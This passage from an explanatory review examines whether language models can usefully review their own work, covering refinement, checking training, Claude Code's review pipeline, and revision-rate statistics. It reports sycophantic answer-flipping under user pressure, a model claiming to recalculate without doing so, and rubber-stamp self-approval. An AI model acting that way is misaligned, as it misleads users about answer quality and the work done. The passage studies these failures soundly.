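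Refinement also used far more computation than a plain vote in this comparison. Both methods started with eight solutions, but a plain vote needs eight model calls and refinement needs 104. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vote added about 19 trillion arithmetic operations to those needed for a single answer, while refinement added about 748 trillion. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods didn't use equal computation. They calculate the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, but a developer can't determine from that figure what a plain vote would have scored with as much computation as refinement.

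They argue that extra solutions would have added little because a model keeps producing similar ones. On one exam, the number of groups of similar solutions rose only from about 1.2 with two solutions to about 2.5 with 32. However, the groups reflect similarity of wording, and solutions with nearly identical wording can reach different answers. The direct test would be a vote over about 100 independent solutions, or however many use as much compute as the refinement.

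Another experiment removed the critique, so that the model revised each solution without first writing down what was wrong with it. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55.6 percent without the critique and 58.0 percent with it. Averaged over all five sets, this model kept about 70 percent of its gain over a plain vote, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about 66 percent. Bilal and colleagues conclude that critiques provide useful feedback, and the scores with them were equal or better on every set. But some differences are tiny. The smaller model's five-point gain on one 40-problem set amounts to two problems. Removing the critique also removed four of the 13 calls used for each solution, so the lower scores could partly reflect less computation.

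The researchers tracked how often revision turned a wrong answer right and a right answer wrong. They present these rates only as curves, and for some models and rounds, revision spoiled more answers than it corrected. The final vote could still improve. Suppose six of the eight solutions to one problem are right, and revision spoils two of them. The remaining four can still win the vote. On a second problem, three solutions are right and four share a wrong answer, and revision corrects one of those four. There is now one fewer right solution in total, but the vote gets both problems right instead of one. A typical pipeline has only one draft, so it has no vote to make up for a bad revision.

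The worked example in the paper shows why a critique needs checking against the answers. It follows one solution to a geometry problem whose answer is 28 degrees. The solution reached 28 degrees in the first round and never changed, yet the researchers present the second-round critique as decisive. The critique's equation, 124 + x + 90 = 180, would make the angle negative. By the measures used for Tanveer's data, this is an objection with no uptake. Another of the eight solutions was right after the third round and wrong after the fourth, but the vote still chose 28 degrees because five solutions agreed on it.

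More rounds did not reliably help either. On one set, Ministral-8B scored 45.0 percent after two rounds, 42.5 after four and 40.0 after five.

### Training a model to check

The methods so far ask an existing model to review its work. Chen and colleagues instead treated checking as a skill a model can learn. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. They rewarded one group of models for solving mathematics problems and the other only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right.

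To train the second group, the researchers had the model attempt each problem eight times and used a program to compare the answers with the known solutions. They discarded unusable attempts and any problem the model never solved, then selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Without that balance, a model whose solutions were mostly right could earn most of its rewards by approving everything, so training could have taught it to rubber-stamp its solutions.

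Both groups trained for 1,000 steps. The researchers then measured how well the models solved problems from six test sets, and how well they judged solutions written by a different model. They also trained some models alternately on solving and checking. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Solving, trained on both in turn | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
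|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models that had only learned to check could solve problems about as well as those that had practised solving them. They also wrote much less. The largest model averaged 1,152 tokens per problem after learning to check and 4,458 after learning to solve. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with better judgement spends less effort on useless checks.

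In another test, GPT-4.1 rewrote the openings of solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, and the models had to continue from there. The models trained to check recovered much more often than the others. This is direct evidence that the training helped them notice and repair errors in a partly written solution, though the checking happened inside a single answer.

The paper's broader claim is that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check them. The results for the two smaller models fit that claim well, but the largest model's checking improved almost as much from training on solving (4.4 points) as from training on checking (5.0 points). Average solving scores were similar after either kind of training, but training on checking gave worse results on some tests. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a difficult competition, the largest model scored 18.1 percent after learning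 to solve and 11.7 percent after learning to check. All the models were small and all the problems were mathematical, so it is unclear how far the results would apply to the much larger models in commercial use.

Chen and colleagues also let the smallest model's judgements of its own solutions influence a vote. Before the model was trained on checking, this changed accuracy by between −3.6 and +0.2 points on four test sets. After training, it added between 0 and 3.4 points. That training required thousands of problems with known answers, so a developer who prompts an off-the-shelf model of this size to check itself should expect results like those from the untrained checker.

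In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) removed the need for known answers. Their model wrote up to eight solutions per question and checked each for factual accuracy, correctness, and whether it led back to the question asked. It repeated each check up to five times. They then trained the model on the solutions that passed every time. With the most solutions and the strictest checking, Qwen3-4B gained 10.0 points on one mathematics competition and 6.7 on another.

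In coding, the model became worse than it had been at the start when the researchers trained it on all its solutions without checking them, but it improved when they trained it on the approved ones. A filter that approved good and bad solutions alike would not have produced that difference, so the approvals must have depended on quality. But this kind of review only has to discard bad work, and it can discard good work too as long as enough remains. A pipeline that has to give a customer an answer can't discard most of its drafts. Even in training, strict checking worked poorly when the model wrote few solutions per question, because too little passed.

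### Code review at Anthropic

The most prominent industry example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's model Claude writes about 90 percent of the tool's own code. In October 2026, Wang and two colleagues reported that from June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to revert fell by more than 40 percent.

Claude reviews most changes and fixes the problems it finds before a person looks at them. It first runs the tests, and then a second agent reads the change in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, several agents search for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. Voting can remove false alarms but can't recover a bug that every searcher missed. Unresolved findings block the merge. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an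 agent commonly fixes what a reviewer found before the change's author returns.

Claude's reviews are only part of the process. Automated tests must pass, and a classifier decides whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people. The tests run again just before the merge. New features start behind flags, switches that turn a feature on or off without changing the code, and Anthropic's staff use the features before customers do. The team also releases changes gradually and has invested in undoing mistakes quickly.

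Any of these layers could have lowered the share of reverts, as could a better author model or smaller pull requests. Flags could lower it without preventing any bugs, because a team can switch off a faulty feature instead of reverting the code. The bug-hunting agents are unlikely to explain the drop by themselves, since Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* shows that they were already reviewing nearly every pull request in March, three months before the comparison begins, though improvements to them since then may have helped. To measure a layer's contribution, Anthropic would have to switch it off for a random sample of changes and compare what went wrong with and without it.

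The number of reverts can also rise while their share of merges falls. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the team would have reverted 20 percent more changes than before. The figures are still evidence against the worry that quality would collapse as the volume of code grew if the same model wrote and reviewed it, but they can't show how many errors the reviews caught.

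*Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by an engineer who blogs as paddo, notes that Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink. The team also turns each past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer only if it improves the score on those tests. The tests measure recall directly, but a set made up only of incidents would not reveal false alarms.

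The engineer's main objection is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, so they may all miss the same bugs. The evidence comes from five weeks of the engineer's own logs, in which models from other companies reviewed code after Claude had. In 29 of 51 reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read another user's files.

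Some of those 51 reviews covered the same change. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the code changed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were not in the code Claude reviewed. Claude also ran at a medium effort setting. A small model extracted the counts from the logs and the engineer only spot-checked them, so paddo calls the result a signal, not a benchmark.

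Two further gaps matter more for judging self-review. The log does not record how many bugs Claude caught in its own reviews, so nobody can calculate its recall. The engineer also did not have Claude review the same changes a second time, which might have found many of the same bugs. The log does include cases where Claude approved code with serious faults, but either a rubber stamp or an imperfect reviewer would do that.

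## The case that self-review only approves or answers again

Sceptics argue that a model reviewing its own draft has nothing new to check it against, because the question and the model's knowledge are unchanged. It can therefore only approve the draft or answer the question again. Approval leaves any errors in place, and a new answer is about as likely to spoil a correct draft as to fix a wrong one. On this view, any real improvement must come from something the experimenters added, such as clearer instructions or a hint about which drafts were wrong.

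### Self-correction without the answer key

Several early papers reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran some of those experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and pointed out that the experiments relied on an answer key. After each attempt, a program compared the answer with the key and stopped the process if the answer was right. The model therefore never reviewed a right answer, so it could not change one to a wrong answer.

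The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school mathematics problems, common-sense questions with five options, and factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 mathematics and 1,221 common-sense questions, GPT-4 answered 200 of each, and both answered 100 factual questions. In each round of review, the model looked for problems with its answer and then answered again using what it found. The table gives accuracy in percent.

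| Model and questions | First answer | Up to two reviews, with answer key | Two reviews, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, factual | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, factual | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

With the answer key to identify wrong answers, random guessing would have corrected half of the errors in two rounds. A wrong answer to a five-option question leaves four options, so a random guess corrects a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. This would have raised GPT-3.5's common-sense score to 87.9 percent, close to what the model achieved by reviewing its answers, and GPT-4's to 91.0 percent, well above what GPT-4 achieved.

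Without the answer key, every score fell. GPT-3.5 kept 74.7 percent of its mathematics answers, which happens to be the same figure as its final accuracy. Of the roughly 330 answers it changed, about 16 more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Its score on the common-sense questions fell 34 points, so it must have changed at least 415 right answers to wrong ones. In one mathematics problem, it correctly calculated that 60 yogurts cost $75 at four for $5. When told to find problems with this answer, it wrote that it had miscalculated and changed the total to $37.50.

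An earlier version of GPT-3.5 had the opposite fault of almost always judging its first answer correct, so Huang and colleagues used a later version for the experiment. Updating the model without changing the prompt could have turned a rubber-stamp reviewer into one that made good answers worse.

The instruction to find problems probably caused much of the collapse on the common-sense questions, since Liu and colleagues avoided it on the same questions by using neutral prompts. Huang and colleagues tried other review prompts on the mathematics problems and still found no improvement. They also argue that searching for an effective review prompt counts as outside help, because the search relies on human feedback or worked examples. The same effort could go into improving the first prompt, which might make the review unnecessary.

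### Conditions for a fair test

Madaan and colleagues' large gain on word lists disappeared when Huang and colleagues improved the first prompt. Madaan and colleagues did not clearly tell the model to use every word in its first draft, then asked it during review which words were missing. Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt and ran the task on GPT-3.5. The model's first drafts included more of the words than Madaan and colleagues' reviewed drafts, and reviewing these first drafts made them worse.

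Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed this literature and set out what an experiment must do to show that a model can correct itself unaided:

- The same model must write and review the draft, with the same information each time. If only the reviewer can search the web, the experiment measures the value of the search.
- The first draft must be the best the model can produce, with instructions as good as those for the review.
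- The review must not use anything that a working pipeline would lack, such as an answer key.

These conditions are enough to show that review improves on the draft. To show that review is the best use of the extra model calls, researchers also need to compare it with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of compute.

In a survey of work up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study that met the conditions and showed prompted models correcting themselves on general tasks. Bai and colleagues did not ask their model to avoid harm in its first reply. Madaan and colleagues gave their model some faulty examples for writing first drafts but suitable ones for reviewing them.

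Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, if a user asks for politicians born in New York, the model can check each name separately. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Kamoi explains that the published successes often involved answers whose faults were easy to see. On other tasks, a model usually fails at the first step, noticing that something is wrong.

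In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues also argue that researchers who report that self-review fails should give the reviewer a strong prompt. They note that most studies, including Huang and colleagues', used simple ones. They also found that training on large amounts of feedback can teach a model to correct itself, and in a later update they mention OpenAI's o1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to recognise its mistakes. The sceptical finding therefore applies to models that are only instructed to review, and it does not show that the kind of training Chen and colleagues used would fail.

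### People and models under the same instructions

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. Each person or model answered a question, then saw the question again with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep that answer, without any other information.

The experiment used three tasks. In the first, participants read 908 film reviews and estimated each review's score from 1 to 10. The second had 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, each with an answer already selected, and participants chose which of four explanations led to that answer. The third had 250 questions about the order of events. The people were crowdworkers in India, about five per question. The table gives results before and after revision, using mean squared error for the film ratings (lower is better) and the percentage of right answers for the other two tasks.

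| Participant | Film ratings (error) | Multiple choice (% right) | Order of events (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
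| People (average) | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

People improved on all three tasks. The models hardly changed on the two tasks with definite answers, and all five got worse at rating films.

People had more room to improve their film ratings, since their first ratings were the least accurate in the table. Even after revision, their average error was larger than the first-pass error of four of the five models. But a poor start can't fully explain their improvement, because the top three annotators began with an error of 1.60, about the same as the best model's, and reduced it to 1.21.

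The instructions may also have put the models at a disadvantage. They described the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the participant's own, and asked whether the participant agreed. A person might recognise their own answer, but a model had no memory of writing it. Tao and colleagues repeated the film task with a neutral prompt that told models to revise only if they found a specific error. The models then made far fewer changes, and their accuracy still fell, but by less.

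An appendix reports tests of two newer models on the multiple-choice task, with five runs each. Accuracy fell from 96.8 to 96.4 percent for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2 to 83.1 percent for GPT-5.2. Both drops are small, and GPT-5-mini had few errors to correct. The results extend the finding to a later generation of models, but only on one task.

### What the information measure adds

Tao and colleagues describe a useful revision as one that gains information about the right answer. To estimate the gain, they run the model ten times and count how often it gives the right answer before and after revision. For a multiple-choice question, the formula is:

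information gain = log₂(share of runs right after revision / share right before)

If the model is right in five runs out of ten before revision and eight after, the gain is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If it goes from eight to five, it loses the same amount. For film ratings, the gain is half of log₂(error before / error after). The errors in the table give a loss of about 0.18 bits for Claude-3.5-Sonnet and a gain of about 0.14 bits for people.

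Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this measure only restates accuracy and squared error, so it isn't independent evidence. It is useful for putting results from different tasks on one scale. The paper first defines information gain as mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and can never be negative. The losses on film ratings must therefore be declines in the quality of the model's predictions.

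A more informative test compares revision with answering again. Tao and colleagues had each model answer all the questions again, ten times with its earlier answer shown and ten times without it. On the multiple-choice task, seeing the earlier answer made no significant difference for four models and lowered Claude-3.5-Sonnet's accuracy from 82.9 to 80.9 percent. On film ratings, all five models did worse when shown their earlier answers.

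The third task produced one exception. Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 54.8 percent on the order of events when it saw its earlier answer and 53.0 percent when it did not, a gain of only four or five questions in 250. The paper says that no model gained significantly, but its table marks this gain as significant (p = 0.002), and it remains significant after a standard correction for the 15 comparisons.

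### Why revising wrong answers more often may not help

On the multiple-choice task, models revised their wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as their right ones. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could detect their errors but failed to fix them. For film ratings, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6.

However, a model that detects no errors could produce the same pattern by answering again. Suppose it always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, and on each of the other 20 it is equally likely to choose the right answer or a particular wrong one. On average, it starts with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If it then answers every question afresh, about five wrong answers become right and about five right answers become wrong. It has revised half of its wrong answers and about 6 percent of its right ones, which is nine times the rate for wrong answers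 as for right ones, but its average score is still 90.

The ratio is high because a model's errors tend to fall on questions where its answers vary. To show that the model had detected errors, Tao and colleagues would need a higher ratio when it saw its earlier answer than when it didn't. They ran both conditions but report the ratio only for revision. A developer who finds that a review step mostly changes wrong answers should not assume that the reviewer is finding errors, because wrong answers also tend to change when a model simply answers again.

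### Telling models which answers are wrong

Tao and colleagues also separated finding errors from fixing them. They told each model whether its multiple-choice answer was right, without revealing the correct choice. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would repair 33.3 percent of its errors.

DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3 percent of the wrong answers and Claude-3.5-Sonnet 37.2 percent. GPT-4o corrected 33.4 percent, no better than guessing, while Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only about 17 percent. All five models still scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with ordinary self-review. Much of the gain came from not changing right answers. When told an answer was right, the models kept it at least 97 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues' answer key had protected right answers in a similar way.

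*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also found large gaps between the share of errors a model detected and the share it corrected. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5 percent of its errors but corrected only 26.8 percent, while a Claude model detected 10 percent and corrected 29.1 percent. The Claude model must therefore have corrected many errors it had not identified, which would be expected if it was mostly answering again.

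In a more open-ended task, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025, *Illusions of reflection*) asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published test question. The models learned which of their questions had failed, explained why, wrote themselves advice and tried again. Of 120 failures that the researchers had classified, 97 were followed by another failure of the same kind.

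The share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 percent, but it could not have fallen, because the models retried only the failures. Weatherhead and colleagues attribute the gains largely to chance. Their figures support this for invented questions, where about 13 percent of retries succeeded, compared with 17 percent of first attempts. When the models had to find existing trick questions, about 44 percent of retries succeeded, compared with 29 percent of first attempts, and chance seems a poor explanation for that improvement. Other models judged whether the questions were valid, and their judgments agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

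### Whether rereading an answer can teach a model anything

Tao and colleagues explain their results with a theoretical argument. A model produces its draft from the question and its own knowledge, so the draft contains nothing new to the model, and rereading it can't reduce the model's uncertainty about the right answer unless information arrives from outside. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that a well-trained model with a good prompt should give its best answer the first time, so any further text is more likely to distract it than to help.

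The argument holds for an ideal reasoner, one that immediately draws every conclusion its information supports. A limited reasoner can learn by doing more computation. Suppose someone glances at the number 8,051 and says it is prime. On a second look, they notice that it equals 90² − 7², which makes it 83 × 97. They have corrected their answer without receiving any new information. In the formal sense of information, they had nothing to learn, because whether 8,051 is prime follows from the number itself. The same is true of any mathematics problem, so we can't use that sense of information to judge whether a second attempt is worthwhile.

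Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which the solver receives a list of logical conditions and must make each variable true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Each model saw the problem again with its first answer and no other help. On average, the second pass removed about 66 percent of the errors. Mistral Large improved from 34.6 to 65.0 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which wrote the drafts in Tanveer's experiment, improved from 60.7 to 82.9 percent.

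These results are hard to explain as the model answering again. If the second answer were another random draw under the same conditions, repairs and damage would be equally common on average, because the two answers would be interchangeable. Mistral Large repaired its answers to 32.5 percent of the problems and damaged only 2.1 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 17.9 percent and damaged none. Stav and colleagues did not test whether several new attempts would have done as well for the same cost. A short program could also have checked these answers more reliably than a model. But the results refute the claim that self-review can never help without outside information.

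The results were very different on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11.0 percent right at first and then 13.5 percent, but only 2.5 percent of the questions were right both times. It lost most of its original right answers and gained slightly more than it lost, which looks much more like answering again. The procedure may explain part of the difference from SAT, because the models wrote a separate critique for the exam questions but not for SAT.

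Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easily answers to each kind of question in a broad reasoning benchmark could be checked. Self-review tended to help more on the kinds rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

The no-new-information argument is therefore most useful where further computation helps little. If a model doesn't know a fact, thinking longer usually won't supply it, which fits the lack of improvement on Huang and colleagues' factual questions. Likewise, a model can't derive the score someone gave a film from the text of the review. The argument also fits Tao and colleagues' finding that almost all of any gain on the multiple-choice task came from the first revision, even over as many as five passes.

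Answering again may also explain some small gains that seem to come from good advice. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models wrote hints for themselves and then answered again, and their accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percent. But the researchers found that the hints were too general, illogical or empty, so the improvement could have come from the second attempt instead.

A third view is that the pipeline's design, rather than the model itself, determines whether self-review approves or corrects an answer. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often left their own errors uncorrected, but they fixed more of them when the word "Wait" was added after a wrong answer. They had some ability to correct themselves that the ordinary prompt did not bring out. The neutral prompts that reduced damage in other experiments, and the large gains on SAT, also suggest that wording and the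 choice of task matter. A developer can give the model outside information too, such as the results of running tests on its code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that a critique does not count as outside evidence merely because a separate model call produced it. Outside evidence can also be wrong, and a test with the wrong expected value can push each new version of a program further from the right behaviour.

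## How often reviews change the answer, and what a low rate means

A self-review that approves everything it is shown will have a revision rate close to zero, so that rate is an obvious check for rubber-stamping, and it is easy to measure. Defenders of self-review reply that good drafts need few changes. To tell whether a low rate reflects rubber-stamping or good drafts in a particular pipeline, a developer has to know how many drafts were wrong and how often the answers would have changed without a review.

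### Revision rates in debate and self-review

*Detection Without Correction* covers five models and four sets of questions: school mathematics, 262 harder mathematics problems, graduate-level science, and 60 problems from the AIME competition. In some runs, a model answered and then reviewed its own answer. In others, three copies of a model debated over five rounds. Each copy answered, read the others' answers and could change its own. The table gives the revision rates and the share of revisions that ended in a wrong answer, in percent. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

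| Model and questions | Debate: revision rate | Debate: revisions ending wrong | Self-review: revision rate | Self-review: revisions ending wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard mathematics | 1.3 | 64 | 1.2 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, science | 1.7 | 53 | 5.2 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard mathematics | 3.1 | 73 | – | 67 |
| GPT-4.1, science | 8.4 | 67 | 21.7 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 9.2 | 79 | 10.2 | 65 |
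| Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics | 11.9 | 94 | – | 89 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, hard mathematics | 13.4 | 80 | – | 66 |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 21.0 | 84 | – | – |

The revision rate depends on both the model and the questions. On the hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 revised its answers in debate seven times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their first answers were about equally accurate (76 and 79 percent). GPT-4.1's rate more than doubled on AIME, where 37 percent of its first answers were right.

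The researchers sort the outcomes into four classes. Keeping a right answer is "boundary", and keeping a wrong one is "inherit-propagate". Changing a wrong answer to a right one (a repair) is "detect-correct", and changing it to another wrong one is "detect-miscorrect", the detection without correction in the paper's title. The researchers also count damage, a change from right to wrong, as detect-miscorrect because fewer than 2 percent of revisions started from a right answer.

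That figure can't hold for every experiment. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to the science questions, it made 126 revisions over three runs, and 43 of them produced a correct answer. Accuracy still fell from 66.5 to 64.5 percent, so at least 43 other revisions, about a third of the total, must have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Accuracy can rise even when most revisions end wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower the score. Researchers found that 53 to 94 percent of revisions end wrong, but this doesn't support their conclusion that extra rounds can't improve expected accuracy unless that share falls. In Tanveer's self-review, 26 of the 35 revisions ended wrong and the score still rose by six points. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME rose from 37 to 45 percent during debate, with 84 percent of revisions ending wrong, though voting among the three copies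 may explain part of that gain.

The researchers treat every changed answer as a detected error, but they acknowledge that an answer can also change because of chance, a new calculation or different formatting. They had a person check 30 cases, most chosen to be difficult, and found that their program had counted 12π and 37.7 as different answers.

### The revision rate to expect from a working review

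In a pipeline that revises only rejected drafts, an answer can change in two ways. The reviewer can reject a wrong draft and the author can act on the objection, or the same can happen to a right draft. Adding the two gives the rate to expect:

expected revision rate = (error rate × recall × uptake) + (share right × false-rejection rate × uptake)

For Tanveer's self-review, this is 0.48 × 0.85 × 0.59 + 0.52 × 0.35 × 0.59, or about 0.24 + 0.11 = 0.35, which matches the observed 35 percent. But the split between the two terms is misleading, because the author acted on justified objections far more often than on mistaken ones. Using a separate uptake for each group changes the terms to 0.32 and 0.03, so a developer who knows both uptakes should use them.

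Now suppose that a review changes 30 answers in 1,000, a revision rate of 3 percent. If 30 of the drafts were wrong, the review could be excellent. A reviewer that rejected 28 of the 30 wrong drafts and 2 of the 970 right ones, with an author that acted on every objection, would produce exactly this rate:

0.03 × 0.933 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.002 × 1 = 0.03

A 3 percent rate doesn't prove that the review is good. A reviewer that picked 30 drafts at random would produce the same rate in the log, but usually only about one of those drafts would be wrong.

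If 400 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, the same rate would be strong evidence that the review was failing. Even if all 30 changes were to wrong drafts, the review would have left 370 wrong drafts unchanged. A fairly good reviewer, with a recall of 80 percent, a false-rejection rate of 5 percent and an uptake of 75 percent, would have changed about 26 percent of the answers.

The share of wrong drafts that a review changed can be no higher than the revision rate divided by the error rate. This ceiling is 100 percent in the first case, which rules nothing out, and 3/40, or 7.5 percent, in the second. The error rate has to be that of the drafts that reach the reviewer, because a reasoning model may have fixed many slips before producing its draft, leaving fewer for a separate review to change.

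By this rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash's review of its hard mathematics answers did very little. The review changed only 1.2 percent of answers, while about 13 percent of the final answers were wrong even under the most lenient marking, so it changed at most about a tenth of the wrong ones. It is unclear from these figures whether the model missed the errors or noticed them and kept its answers.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a still clearer case. OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly before review and the same 533 after it. The review prompt told the model to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. The model explicitly chose to keep its answer 869 times. In another 432 cases the pipeline kept the answer by default, so about a third of the apparent approvals came from a rule in the software.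 A cautious prompt doesn't always have this effect. In a run of the same type, Llama-3.1-8B chose to change 731 answers, and its accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent.

### How often answers change without a review

A revision rate also includes changes that would have happened without any criticism. To measure how many, a developer can run the author model twice on the same questions with no review and count how often the answers differ. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one nine times in ten. Two independent runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. A review step that ignored the draft and answered such questions again would revise 18 percent of the answers and leave accuracy at 90 percent.

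Repeated reviews can also keep changing answers after accuracy has stopped improving. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each round by two fixed rates: the share of right answers that stay right and the share of wrong answers that become right. If these rates are 95 and 20 percent, accuracy approaches 0.20/(0.05 + 0.20) = 80 percent. At that point, each round makes four in 100 answers wrong and corrects four others, so at least 8 percent of answers keep changing while accuracy stays the same. The researchers asked eight models the same questions again for five rounds, and accuracy closely followed the predicted curves.

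Some questions are more prone to these chance changes than others. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, found that answers flip mostly where the model's two leading options are close in probability. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so a low noise floor does not mean that the drafts are accurate.

Two independent runs are the wrong control for a reviewer that can see the draft. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations in which a user challenged a model's answer. For the control, they deleted only the challenge and kept the request to answer again. On difficult arithmetic questions, three models changed at most 1.1 percent of their answers in this control, whereas independent runs would have disagreed 27 to 41 percent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 percent of its answers without a challenge.

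The choice of control can reverse the conclusion. If a review changes 5 percent of answers, that is far fewer than in a control where 30 percent change, but far more than in one where 1 percent change. If the reviewer sees the draft, the developer should use the same call without the request for criticism as the control. Two independent runs are the right comparison when the second call answers in a new conversation without the draft.

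Seeing the earlier answer also makes a model less responsive to good advice. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B short notes with the correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The model corrected 80 percent of its answers when its earlier attempt was absent, and 23 percent when the attempt and its reasoning were included. A low revision rate may therefore come from the way the pipeline presents the draft, even if the reviewer's advice is good.

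Noise can also affect scores. In the word-guessing game Wordle, Stav and colleagues found that Mistral Large revised none of its guesses during self-review, so the review can't have affected its score. The score still fell from 0.018 without review to 0.003 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How wording and pressure move the rate

Huang and Zhang's experiment also measured how much the wording of a challenge matters. They gave eleven models 240 short accounts of people's actions and asked whether each action was morally wrong or acceptable. They then added one line from the user and asked for a final answer. The averages below cover ten of the models and show how much more often answers changed than in the control.

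| What the user added | Extra changes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" or an insult | 1.8 to 2.9 |
| A statement that the answer was not right | 7.5 to 8.8 |
| A statement that the opposite answer was right | 12 to 13 |

Models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38 points more often when the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, but only 5 points more often when the user said "I don't think your answer is right." The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 13 and 22 points. A developer who wants to know how easily a model changes its answer when challenged has to test it with the wording the pipeline uses.

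The moral questions have no agreed answers, so those changes can't be counted as corrections or mistakes. Huang and Zhang therefore also tested six of the models on arithmetic questions. The model had to follow a short program that repeatedly updates two counters, then say whether one counter ended above or below a threshold. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer was 68 to 75 percentage points higher than in the control, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

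In one of these conversations, Haiku correctly answered that the counter ended below 93.5 (the true value was 87). When the user disagreed, Haiku said it would recalculate carefully, showed no calculation, and gave a new value of 94. In a log, that reply would look like a thorough review that had found a mistake.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to doubt much more usefully, by checking its work. It showed calculations in 15 percent of its replies in the control and in 70 to 91 percent under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85 and 94 percent of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer.

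Zhang found a similar pattern with review prompts, which differ somewhat from a user's challenge. Eleven models reviewed the same first answers to yes-or-no reading questions under five instructions, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least with a neutral prompt. The more forceful instructions to change answers added more errors than corrections. Rewriting one sentence of a prompt can therefore raise the revision rate while making the pipeline less accurate.

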